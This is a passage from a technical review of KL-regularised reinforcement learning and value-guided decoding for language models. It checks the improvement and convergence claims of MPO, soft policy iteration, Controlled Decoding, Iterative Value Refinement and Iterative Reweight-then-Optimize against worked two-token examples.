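Abdolmaleki and colleagues claim a guarantee for networks, but it concerns a joint objective J(θ, q), the regularised return of q with its KL measured from the network π_θ. They analyse a version of MPO in which the second step is a single gradient step towards q. They claim that J(θ, q) does not fall between rounds if this step is small enough, so the algorithm converges to a local maximum.

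The network's own return can fall even when the joint objective J(θ, q) rises. In the two-prompt example, the best fit raises the joint objective from 45.31 to 45.33 while the return drops from 23 to 19.6. The joint objective is high because q still does well on both prompts, and q can differ from the network, subject to a KL penalty.

The proof contains several harmless errors. It requires q to be positive wherever π is, but a finite KL requires π to be positive wherever q is. It uses β for the step size in the update and η in the claim (α is the KL penalty coefficient). The guaranteed gain should also scale with the squared norm of the gradient.

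The last step has a more serious problem. The value of q depends on the states that q visits, but the proof calculates it with the states that π visits. This matters because the claim is false in general. In a modified two-token example, success after B gives a reward of 20 but has probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Under the old policy, B is worth about 0.0009, so q shifts towards A at the first token, and the gradient step moves the network the same way. But q almost always succeeds after B, so B is worth about 10 under q even after subtracting the KL penalty.

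When every token at every prefix has its own adjustable score, a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers J(θ, q) from 4.058 to 4.042. J(θ, q) also falls with smaller steps and with a discount factor close enough to 1, so neither the step size nor the network's capacity causes the decrease.

A different first step would restore the guarantee. Suppose each round first improves the network's fit to the current q, averaged over the states that q visits, which raises J(θ, q) with q held fixed. If the round then finds the best q for the new network over whole trajectories, J(θ, q) rises again or stays the same. MPO optimises only one step ahead and restarts from π_θ in each round, so its new q can be worse than the old one. Solving the whole regularised problem in every round takes a lot of computation, but one round of soft policy iteration, starting from the old q with the new network as the reference,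 would be enough for the guarantee.

### The control experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the practical version of MPO on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. It solved them all with the same optimisation settings and on average needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories, or a million samples, to reach its best performance. PPO took about ten times as long on several tasks. On a harder obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO matched PPO's final performance after about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million.

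Much of this advantage probably comes from reusing old data, which PPO does not do. In an ablation on three of the tasks, an ordinary policy-gradient method that learned values the same way also performed well when its entropy bonus was the right size, but that size varied from task to task. MPO's clearest advantage over that method was that its KL limits did not need tuning for each task.

MPO's results were weaker on five Atari games, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues present as a proof of concept. It scored higher than deep Q-learning on Pong (20.9 against 19.5) and Tennis (22.2 against 12.2), but lower on Breakout, Q*bert and Boxing.

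The learning curves for the control tasks are medians over ten runs, so, like TRPO's, they cannot establish monotonic improvement. They also come from a version that uses estimated values and takes many gradient steps per round, and neither part of the theorem applies to that version.

### Soft policy iteration with a fixed reference

MPO's reweighting raises the raw return, but J_β also depends on the distance from the original model. Soft policy iteration includes that distance in the values. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents it for an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. For a uniform reference over N actions, the KL is log N minus the entropy, so this objective differs from the KL-penalised one only by β log N per step. For text, that constant would favour long responses, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the entropy version would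 add an extra 11.5β for every token.

In the KL version, let Q_k(s, a) be the expected reward after adding token a to prefix s, if π_k writes the rest, minus β times the KL between π_k and π_ref over those later tokens. V_k(s) is the corresponding value of the prefix and includes the KL of the next token as well. Each round computes these regularised values for the current policy and then reweights the original model:

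π_{k+1}(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_k(s, a)/β) / Z_k(s)

where Z_k(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The old policy influences the new one only through Q_k.

To see that J_β rises, consider any distribution p for the next token at prefix s, with π_k writing the rest. Its regularised value is

E_p[Q_k(s, a)] − β KL(p‖π_ref) = β log Z_k(s) − β KL(p‖π_{k+1})

With p = π_k this is V_k(s). With p = π_{k+1} the last term disappears. Switching to the new policy for one token therefore gains exactly β KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}), which is never negative. The Bellman operator for π_{k+1}, with KL measured from π_ref, is monotone for the same reason as before, so following the new policy throughout is at least as good as switching for one token. Adding up the one-step gains gives the exact size of the improvement:

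J_β(π_{k+1}) − J_β(π_k) = β E[Σₜ KL(π_k(·|sₜ)‖π_{k+1}(·|sₜ))], averaging over responses that π_{k+1} writes

For responses of at most T tokens, the policy reaches π* in at most T rounds. At a prefix with one token left, Q_k is the reward, so the first round gives the optimal distribution there. In the second round, prefixes with two tokens left have correct values, because the policy is already optimal after them. Each later round extends this by one token towards the start of the response.

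The two-token example therefore takes two rounds. The first is the same as MPO's, because the reference has no KL from itself and its raw and regularised values agree. In the second, the regularised values are already the optimal ones, 0.5 for A and 0.906 for B, and reweighting the reference by them gives π*:

| Policy | Probability of B | Success after B | Raw reward | KL from reference | Regularised objective |
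|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |
| After round one | 0.389 | 0.600 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.633 |
| After round two | 0.600 | 0.600 | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.723 |

The second round changes only the first token. The KL divergence between the old and new policies at that token, with the expectation taken under the old policy, is 0.090, which matches the rise in J_β from 0.633 to 0.723.

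Raw reward also rises in both rounds here, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If we start instead from the policy that always writes B and succeeds, one round raises J_β from −0.298 to 0.691 but lowers the raw reward from 5 to 1.68.

### Convergence with discounting and errors

Problems with no fixed end need a different convergence argument. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) proves that, with discounting and a KL penalty from a fixed reference, the optimal regularised value is the only bounded solution of its Bellman equation. If soft policy iteration leaves a policy unchanged, that policy's value satisfies the equation, so the policy is optimal.

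*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) bounds the convergence rate of the entropy version. Each round multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ, whatever the value of β, and convergence becomes much faster near the optimum. At γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error after about 690 rounds. The bound guarantees no reduction at γ = 1, so the argument for text has to rely on the limited length of a response.

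If the estimated Q-values contain errors, the policy still converges at a similar rate until its gap to the optimum shrinks to a certain level. Cen and colleagues show that this level is proportional to the largest Q-value error at any state and action. Once the gap is smaller than that, another round can make the policy worse.

### Fitting in the other direction

Haarnoja and colleagues also consider policies restricted to a class, such as Gaussians. At each state, the new policy is the π′ in the class that minimises KL(π′‖target), where the target is the reweighted distribution. By the identity above, this is equivalent to maximising the regularised value of the next action. The old policy is also in the class, so the new one cannot do worse. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the best one in the class.

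MPO's fitting step uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(target‖π′), and the results can differ greatly. In the two-prompt example, minimising KL(π′‖q) gives almost all the probability to Y, because Y earns 40 on average over the two prompts and X earns 6. This raises the return from 23 to 40, whereas MPO's fit reduced it to 19.6.

In multi-step problems, this guarantee still requires a separate best fit at every state. A neural network shares its weights between states, so improving the fit at one can worsen it at another. Haarnoja and colleagues say the exact procedure is possible only when the policy is a table with an entry for every state. Their practical algorithm, soft actor-critic, alternates gradient steps on a value network and a policy network, averaged over stored states. This averaging brings back the problem of rarely visited states that TRPO's penalty was meant to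 control.

### Both updates as mirror descent

Ordinary gradient ascent maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure, such as a KL divergence, which suits probabilities better. A general update of this kind has two penalties. At each state it chooses the distribution p that maximises

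E_p[Q_k(s, a)] − β KL(p‖π_ref) − λ KL(p‖π_k)

where Q_k is the regularised value at price β. The solution is

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(β/(β+λ)) × π_k(a|s)^(λ/(β+λ)) × exp(Q_k(s, a)/(β+λ))

Setting λ = 0 gives soft policy iteration. Setting β = 0 removes the fixed reference, so Q_k is the raw value, and the update becomes MPO's reweighting with λ as the price. The same algebra as before gives the one-step gain in the objective with price β:

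(β + λ) KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}) + λ KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k)

Both gain formulas above are special cases. Since neither term can be negative, the objective cannot fall, whatever the value of λ. The value of β determines what that objective is. With β = 0, the objective is the raw return, and repeated rounds can take the policy far from the original model, as in Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize, a later method for language models.

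Cen and colleagues study this family with an entropy bonus, as a form of the natural policy gradient, and also express each round's gain in terms of the KL between the old and new policies. In the notation used here, each round multiplies their error bound by 1 − (1−γ)β/(β+λ). With λ = 9β, convergence therefore takes about ten times as many rounds as soft policy iteration. When β = 0, the factor is 1 and the bound no longer shrinks. They cite an earlier result for that case, in which the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best return grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

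*A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derived several reinforcement-learning algorithms by applying mirror descent to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extended the theory to a larger class of regularisers. They replace the maximum over actions in the usual Bellman operator with a Legendre–Fenchel transform, which is the maximum, over all distributions on actions, of expected Q minus the regulariser. When the regulariser is β KL(p‖π_ref), the transform is β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), and its gradient with respect to Q is the exponentially reweighted policy. Their theory also covers methods that only partly evaluate a policy before updating it.

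*Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a general framework of this kind converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) combines mirror descent with temporal-difference updates, which adjust a value estimate after looking one step ahead. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. A language model has too many possible prefixes to store their values in a table, so a developer has to learn the values with a network. The developer can then either reweight the model's probabilities as it generates text or train the model's weights to match the result, as iterative preference optimisation does.

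## Controlled Decoding and Iterative Value Refinement: guiding a frozen model with a learned value function

Value-guided decoding changes how a language model writes without changing its weights. A second network, often a smaller one, reads a partial response and estimates the reward the finished response will receive. As the frozen model writes, the decoding algorithm uses these estimates to make higher-scoring tokens, or blocks of tokens, more likely. A developer can change the reward or the strength of the guidance without retraining the language model, but every response takes more computation.

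Controlled Decoding (2024) uses a value function for the original model, which is enough to guarantee improvement in one round. Iterative Value Refinement (2025) adds further rounds, using value functions for the guided policy. These value functions leave out the KL penalty, so whether any proof guarantees improvement in the later rounds depends on which policy the method reweights.

### Controlled Decoding's per-token objective

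Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, pose a separate problem at every token. Let Q_ref(s, a) be the expected reward if the reference policy finishes the response after prefix s and token a, and let V_ref(s) be its average over the reference's own choice of a. The next-token distribution π should maximise

Σ π(a|s) Q_ref(s, a) − V_ref(s) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)), summing over tokens a

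The first two terms give the expected advantage over the reference. Mudgal and colleagues multiply this advantage by a weight λ, which is 1/β here. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the unique maximiser is

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_ref(s, a)/β)

The proof uses the same substitution as the derivation of the formula for π*. The first round of both MPO and soft policy iteration gives the same result when they start from the reference, so with exact values neither the raw reward nor J_β can fall below the reference's.

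The network that estimates these values is called a prefix scorer, and Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train it. CD-FUDGE, based on an earlier method by Yang and Klein, samples responses from the reference and fits every prefix to the final reward:

½ Σₜ (V_θ(sₜ) − r(y))²

A single response's reward is a noisy label for V_ref(sₜ), but the average reward over the reference model's completions from sₜ equals V_ref(sₜ), so the gradient is correct on average. The convergence theorem also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which makes every stationary point a global minimum but which neural networks may not satisfy.

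The other method, CD-Q, replaces r(y) with the network's average prediction one token later, Σ π_ref(a|sₜ) V_θ(sₜ, a), and uses the reward only at the end of the response. Its training responses can come from any model, but computing the average requires the reference model's probabilities. Although CD-Q resembles Q-learning, it averages over actions instead of taking the maximum, so it estimates the value of the reference policy.

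### What reference values leave out

Q_ref assumes that the reference will write the rest of the response, but the guided policy writes it instead. The optimal regularised value allows for this. For a given prefix and next token, the two are

Q_ref = E[r] and Q* = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where both averages run over the reference's completions. Q* is never smaller, and for large β it exceeds Q_ref by about the variance of the reward divided by 2β. A token that leads to varied rewards is therefore worth more than its average suggests, because later guidance can favour the good completions. Controlled Decoding leaves this out, so in the two-token example it gives B a probability of 0.389, when the optimum is 0.60.

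If Q* exceeds Q_ref by the same amount for every candidate token, the difference cancels in normalisation and the two policies agree at that prefix, but in general they differ. Mudgal and colleagues write the reference's value as V⋆, a symbol that usually denotes the optimal value. They do note that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the sequence-level one, and their claim to sample from a solution to the reinforcement-learning objective concerns the token-level problem.

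Stronger guidance cannot make up for this, and it can reduce the reward even when the reference values are exact. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the raw reward from 1.47 to 1.79, but lowering it further to 0.2 reduces the reward to 0.93. As β approaches zero, the policy always chooses A, for a reward of 0.5.

Reference values do have the practical advantage of being easy to combine. They are plain averages, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate values. A developer can therefore train one scorer per reward and choose the weights while generating text. Optimal regularised values do not add up in this way. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length. The first scorer alone made responses longer. A negative weight on length removed the increase, but the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness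 also fell.

### Choosing blocks instead of reweighting tokens

Controlled Decoding also has a blockwise version, which samples K continuations of M tokens each from the frozen model, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, then repeats this for the next block. This resembles best-of-K sampling, which generates K complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward, but the user can see the first block after M tokens.

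With exact reference values, choosing the best block cannot lower the expected raw reward, but it can lower J_β at a given β. In the two-token example, with K = 2 and one-token blocks, the raw reward rises from 0.275 to 0.400, but the KL is 0.132, so J_β at β = 1 falls from 0.275 to 0.268. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design blockwise decoding to solve the sequence-level problem. They justify it by its results and by Yang and colleagues' finding that best-of-K comes close to the KL-regularised optimum.

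The experiments on both versions used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the frozen model and as the starting point for the scorer. One task rewarded longer replies in Reddit conversations, and length can be measured without error. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL as best-of-K with K = 50. The KL figures for both are upper bounds. For best-of-K, the bound is log K − (K−1)/K, which is 2.93 nats at K = 50. The same formula bounds the KL of each block in blockwise decoding, giving 0.96 nats per block at K = 6. Three blocks therefore have about the same KL bound as one choice among 50 full responses.

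On the length task, token-level guidance also gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model's weights directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, however, it hardly improved on the baselines. Blockwise guidance gave a substantial gain there, though a smaller one than best-of-K. On summarisation, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, a variant of DPO, but again fell short of best-of-K.

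The quality of the scorer probably explains part of this difference. On pairs of test responses that people had ranked, both scorers picked the preferred response about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. Changing one token usually changes the expected reward very little, so a noisy scorer can easily get the order wrong. Expected reward differs more between longer blocks, and larger blocks did give better trade-offs, up to 32 tokens, the largest size Mudgal and colleagues tried.

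Guidance also worked on models that the scorer had not been trained on. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 8, applied to a DPO-trained model, reached a total KL of about 5 nats, half from DPO and half from the guidance. Its win rate was similar to that of CD-Q alone with K = 32.

### Search variants

Other methods use a value function to search further ahead. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) takes its value function from PPO, which trains one alongside the policy to compute advantages. Developers usually deploy only the policy and often do not save the value model. The paper proposes keeping it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations and spends more computation on the promising branches.

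*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares two sources of values. Explicit values come from a prefix scorer trained like CD-FUDGE. Implicit values are the logarithm of the ratio of a small model's probabilities after DPO training to its probabilities before. Explicit values were more useful for ranking chunks of text in a beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once. They had little effect when used to reweight single tokens, while implicit values clearly helped in a task that rewarded positive film reviews.

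One possible theoretical reason is that, if DPO training reaches its optimum, the log-ratio at each token is (Q* − V*)/β, which already accounts for later guidance. But the two kinds of value also come from different training procedures, and the comparison does not separate these explanations. Integrated value guidance uses implicit values for tokens and explicit values for chunks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.51% to 26.51%.

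A guided search does not need a reward model. In *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues aim to sample from the model's own distribution raised to a power α > 1, which favours responses that already have high probability. This is the same as exponential reweighting with log π_ref(y) as the reward and β = 1/(α−1). The sampler still has to estimate how each partial response will turn out.

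### Refining the values in rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, try to move beyond reference values by re-estimating values as the policy changes. Their method is called Iterative Value Refinement or Iterative Value Function Optimization. The frozen model first writes four responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. A value network then learns to predict the final reward from every prefix, with the same squared-error loss as CD-FUDGE. Reweighting the frozen model by exp(V_θ/β) gives a guided policy, which writes the responses for the next round of training.

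Liu, Li and colleagues say that sampling several responses per prompt reduces the variance of the value estimates. But each prefix still gets its label from the one response that contains it, and two responses to the same prompt may share only a few opening tokens. The benefit more likely comes from giving the network more examples to average over. In their tests, results improved with up to four samples per prompt, and a fifth added little.

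To save computation, the software scores only the 20 most probable next tokens, and only at every second or fourth position. It gives any other token the value of the current prefix, in effect treating it as average. If the reference values are exact, the first round still cannot lower the raw reward or J_β under these shortcuts. Scoring every token took 2.7 times as long as scoring every fourth one for summaries, and 4.4 times as long for dialogue.

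### Which policy the second round reweights

The paper describes the second round in two incompatible ways. Its equation for the guided policy reweights the original reference by the latest values, but its pseudocode overwrites the base policy with the guided policy at the end of each round, so the next round reweights that policy instead. In both cases, the value network learns to predict the reward with no KL penalty subtracted.

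Liu, Li and colleagues do not say which version they ran, but their paper suggests, though not conclusively, that they kept the original reference. Their main experiments used two rounds, and both versions draw the second round's training responses from the same policy, so the versions differ only once the second value function guides the output. For evaluation, they varied β in a formula that reweights the base policy, and measured KL from that policy. They also describe a single value model, whereas reweighting the first guided policy requires both rounds' values, as in Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize.

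The guarantee depends on which policy is reweighted and which values are used. Reweighting the previous round's policy by raw values is MPO's update, so with exact values the raw reward cannot fall. Soft policy iteration reweights the original reference by regularised values, which ensures that J_β cannot fall. Neither proof covers reweighting the original reference by raw values.

In the two-token example, all three methods have the same first round, with a raw reward of 1.47 and a J_β of 0.633. After it, B succeeds with probability 0.60, so its raw value is 3.0, against a regularised value of 0.906. The second rounds differ sharply:

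| Policy reweighted in round two | Values | Raw reward | KL from the original | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | Regularised | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.723 |
| Original reference | Raw | 2.81 | 2.36 | 0.451 |
| Round-one policy | Raw | 4.47 | 4.37 | 0.093 |

With the original reference and raw values, the probability of B rises to 0.924, well above the optimal 0.60. The raw reward nearly doubles, but J_β falls from 0.633 to 0.451. A third round changes nothing, so the method converges to a policy with a lower J_β than it had after one round. Overwriting the base policy gives a higher reward but lowers J_β below the reference's 0.275.

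The fixed-reference version can also lower the raw reward. Suppose that A always earns 4 instead of 0.5. In the first round B seems nearly worthless, so the policy chooses A 98% of the time. B then has a raw value of 3.0, much closer to A's. The second round starts again from the original equal odds, so the smaller difference in value raises B's probability to 27%. The raw reward falls from 3.98 to 3.73 and J_β from 3.34 to 3.06, even though there is no estimation error.

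Liu, Li and colleagues define their target as the expected reward when the optimal policy writes the rest of the response, with no KL term subtracted. In the original example, that target is 0.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so even a network that predicted it perfectly would give the policy with J_β = 0.451. To give π*, the network would have to learn the optimal regularised value, which Q♯ and Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization are designed to learn.

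### The argument from coverage

Liu, Li and colleagues support the extra rounds with an informal argument about coverage, which is how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the responses the target policy would produce. A value network learns little about responses that never appear in its data. In the example, the reference writes a successful B with probability 0.005, so four samples for a prompt include at least one only 2% of the time. After an exact first round, the probability rises to 0.234, and four samples include at least one 65% of the time.

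One measure of coverage is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the data policy's. For the reference policy this ratio is 72, because the optimal policy writes a successful B with probability 0.36. After the first round it falls to 1.5. The coverage argument holds here, but the first value network must be trained on some successes before it can increase their number. Those successes may come from other, similar prompts.

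The argument is less convincing as a justification for every further round. It starts from an assumption that expresses the gap between optimal and estimated values as a difference between averages over the tokens that each policy visits. Liu, Li and colleagues then say that iteration improves coverage and therefore reduces the gap, but they do not bound either change. The averaged expression is also an argmax over actions, which would return a token instead of a reward, and it contains no KL penalty.

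Moving a policy towards higher reward improves its coverage of the optimal policy only until it overshoots. In the example, the second round with raw values and the original reference lowers the probability of A to 0.076, compared with 0.4 under the optimal policy, and the largest ratio rises from 1.5 to 5.3. If the second round reweights the previous policy instead, failures after B become so rare that the largest ratio is 61, almost as high as at the start.

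An experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, offers some indirect evidence that varied training data helps. Liu, Li and colleagues trained one value function on responses from a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another on responses from an "uncensored" version, then used each to guide both models. The value function trained on the uncensored model's responses did better with both. It raised the safety-trained model's safety rate from 92.87% to 97.48%, while the other value function raised it to 96.14%. It raised the uncensored model's rate from 65.27% to 86.17%, while the other raised it to 81.04%. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's more diverse responses made better training data. With 200 test prompts, the gap between the two value functions is about three responses for the safety-trained model and about ten for the uncensored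 one.

### Experiments with Iterative Value Refinement

The summarisation experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, 1-billion-parameter models for the reward and the values, and 300 Reddit posts for testing. At a token-level KL of 0.8, Iterative Value Refinement reached a reward of about 3.5, while the other decoding methods stayed below 3.2. If that KL is an average per token, a summary of the maximum length, 64 tokens, has a total KL of about 51 nats. Mudgal and colleagues kept the KL below 10, beyond which they saw significant signs of overfitting to the reward.

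The reward from three other decoding methods fell once the KL exceeded 0.4. Liu, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods have limited ability to balance reward against closeness to the base policy. However, two of the three use values for the reference policy, and the two-token example shows that strong guidance with such values can lower the reward even without estimation errors.

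For dialogue the policy had 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the responses against the base policy's:

| Method | GPT-4 win rate over the base policy |
|---|---|
| FUDGE | 64.85% |
| IPO | 66.55% |
| VAS, another value-guided method | 68.49% |
| DPO | 72.45% |
| Iterative Value Refinement | 77.52% |

This comparison is useful because the judge is separate from the reward model used to train the value function. But with one response to each of 300 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the 5-point lead over DPO is not decisive. Averaging over five random seeds only partly reduces the error, because the prompts may be unrepresentative.

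In the instruction-following experiment, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of FUDGE and VAS. A value function trained on responses from the 3-billion-parameter model also guided models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and raised the average reward of all three by 11 to 13 points.

Liu, Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds on dialogue, using a beam search that ranks blocks of text by value, without the KL penalty. The average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, where they compared only one and two rounds, the reward rose just from 4.25 to 4.3. The second round also gives the network more training data, but a fifth sample per prompt helped only a little, which suggests that extra data from the base policy would not have produced the whole gain on dialogue.

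These figures are raw reward-model scores for a search procedure that the improvement proofs don't cover. Checking J_β would require the sampled policy's reward and KL after each round at a fixed β, but the paper's curves of reward against KL compare methods, not rounds.

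## Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize: adding a new value function each round

Each round of Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize (IRO) reweights the previous round's policy, whereas Iterative Value Refinement left unclear whether it does the same. To do this, the software keeps every earlier value function. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, designed IRO for models whose weights the developer cannot change. They compare it to OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which trains a model on a customer's own prompts and reward. IRO needs only a reward model for complete responses and a way to sample continuations of a partial response.

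### One round

Each round begins much as it does in Iterative Value Refinement. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a new value network is trained to predict the final reward from every prefix. The first network starts from the reward model's weights, and each later one starts from the previous network's. The new network is then added to the earlier ones, and together they guide the frozen model in the next round.

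Let V_k(s) be the expected raw reward when π_k completes the prefix s, and let s′ be s with token a added. The update is MPO's reweighting:

π_t(a|s) = π_{t−1}(a|s) exp(V_{t−1}(s′)/β_{t−1}) / Z_{t−1}(s)

The same formula gives π_{t−1} in terms of π_{t−2}, and so on back to the frozen model. Each Z depends only on the prefix, so it is the same for every candidate token, and one normalisation at the end replaces them all:

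π_t(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(V_0(s′)/β_0 + V_1(s′)/β_1 + … + V_{t−1}(s′)/β_{t−1})

Round t penalises KL only from π_{t−1}, so the reference changes each round even though π_ref appears in this formula. The exponent therefore grows with every round. If all the value functions were the same, three rounds with β equal to 1, 2 and 2.5 would multiply the values by 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, the same as a single round with β ≈ 0.53.

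Keeping every network takes memory, though Zhang and colleagues say that two or three are often enough. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) object in *MAVIS* that memory use would scale poorly for a developer who wants to balance several rewards, because each reward would need its own series of networks.

### Whether each round improves the policy

Zhang and colleagues derive the update from TRPO's surrogate objective. They maximise it subject to a constraint on the KL divergence from the previous policy, averaged over prefixes sampled from that policy, and β is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. They cite TRPO for the claim that solving this problem guarantees monotonic improvement, but TRPO's theorem does not cover a constraint on the average KL.

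The claim is still true when the values are exact, because this is MPO's update and the monotone-operator proof covers it. The proof applies to each round separately, so β can change between rounds.

Estimated values weaken this. Suppose that a value network's error is at most e at every prefix, and let q be the new policy and π the old one. The gain identity from MPO holds exactly for the estimates, and replacing them with the true values changes each of the two averages by at most e. The true one-step gain is therefore at least

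β[KL(q‖π) + KL(π‖q)] − 2e

If this is non-negative at every prefix, the performance difference lemma guarantees that the raw reward does not fall. The condition is stricter than necessary, because an error shared by all the candidate tokens at a prefix cancels in the normalisation.

The condition fails first where the policy has little left to gain. In the two-token example with β = 1, the first round raises the chance of success after B from 0.010 to 0.600. This increases reward by 2.95, so the condition holds for errors up to 1.47. The third round raises the chance from 0.9955 to 0.99997, a gain of only 0.022 in reward, so an error above 0.011 voids the guarantee. At the first token, A and B differ by only 0.45 under the reference, and an error of 0.025 already voids the guarantee there in the first round.

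Raising β over time, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, makes each step smaller, so a given value error is more likely to exceed the estimated gain. It also lowers the largest possible loss per token, which is e²/(4β). Late rounds with a large β are therefore unlikely to do much harm, but the proof can no longer show that they help.

### Raw reward rises and the original objective falls

Zhang and colleagues aim to maximise raw reward and use the KL term only to limit each step, so a developer who also cares about distance from the original model gets no guarantee about J_β. The table shows the two-token example over three exact rounds, first with β = 1 throughout and then with the increasing values that Zhang and colleagues used for instruction following. In both cases, J_β is calculated with a KL weight of 1 and the original reference.

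| Round | Raw reward, β = 1 | J_β | Raw reward, β = 1, 2, 2.5 | J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| One | 1.47 | 0.633 | 1.47 | 0.633 |
| Two | 4.47 | 0.093 | 3.43 | 0.480 |
| Three | 4.99 | −0.287 | 4.62 | 0.016 |

With β = 1, the second round raises the probability of B from 0.389 to 0.886 and the probability of success after B to 0.996, and J_β falls below its value for the reference policy. The increasing schedule only delays this drop. As the rounds continue, the policy approaches one that always writes B and succeeds, which is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues described.

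Carleton and colleagues also point out that Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize sets no explicit limit on KL from the reference. Their own method, MAVIS, retrains a single value network each round and always reweights the original model. For discounted problems with exact regularised values, their theorem gives much the same guarantee as soft policy iteration. In their practical training procedure, however, the KL penalty in the value labels is optional. Without it, MAVIS combines raw values with the original reference, a case that neither improvement proof covers.

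### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for estimated values. Let R(π) be the expected raw reward of π, R_best the highest that any policy can achieve, r_max the largest possible reward and H the maximum length in tokens. The developer runs T rounds with m training responses in each, and sets β_t = √(t+1)/ω, where ω is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, some round t₀ satisfies

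R_best − R(π_{t₀}) ≤ 2 r_max H √(log T log κ / T) + 2H √(256 κ r_max² log(2T|F|/δ) / m)

The first term is the error from stopping after T rounds, and the second is the error from learning the values from samples. The coverage constant κ is the largest ratio, over all prefixes and next tokens, of the best policy's probability of reaching the prefix and then choosing the token to the frozen model's probability of doing the same. |F| is the number of functions the value network can represent.

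To obtain the first term, Zhang and colleagues compare each policy with the best one, π_best, at the prefixes that π_best visits. The reweighting formula limits how much better π_best's next token is, on average, than π_t's:

r_max²/(2β_t) + β_t [KL(π_best‖π_t) − KL(π_best‖π_{t+1})]

Dividing by β_t and summing over the rounds cancels all the intermediate KL divergences. This leaves the KL from π_best to the frozen model, which κ bounds, and a sum of 1/β_t², which grows only like log T under this schedule. The result bounds a weighted average of the gaps over all T rounds.

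At least one round must be as good as the average, so the theorem guarantees that at least one of the T rounds is good, but it does not show which. If the values are exact, the reward never falls from one round to the next, so the last round is at least as good as any other. Otherwise, the developer has to measure the reward after every round and keep the best policy.

The increasing schedule converges more slowly than a constant or decreasing one. Ignoring the logarithm, the first term shrinks like 1/√T, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of 1/T for constant β and a faster one for decreasing β. They prefer the increasing schedule because they found it more stable and because they want the final model to stay close to the original. The model still drifts from the original, but more slowly, since the sum of the 1/β_t grows like 2ω√T.

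The theorem shows how the error shrinks, but its bound is too loose to predict the error's size. In the two-token example, the best response has probability 0.005 under the reference, so κ is 200. With r_max = 5, H = 2 and T = 3, the first term of the bound alone is 27.9, though no policy can fall short of the best reward by more than 5. That term drops below 5 only after more than 500 rounds. In the table above, three rounds with β = 1 came within 0.01 of the best reward.

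The second term halves when the developer collects four times as many responses per round. Its numerical value is of little practical use, because log|F| can be about 11 billion for a network with a billion 16-bit weights. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true value function in every round.

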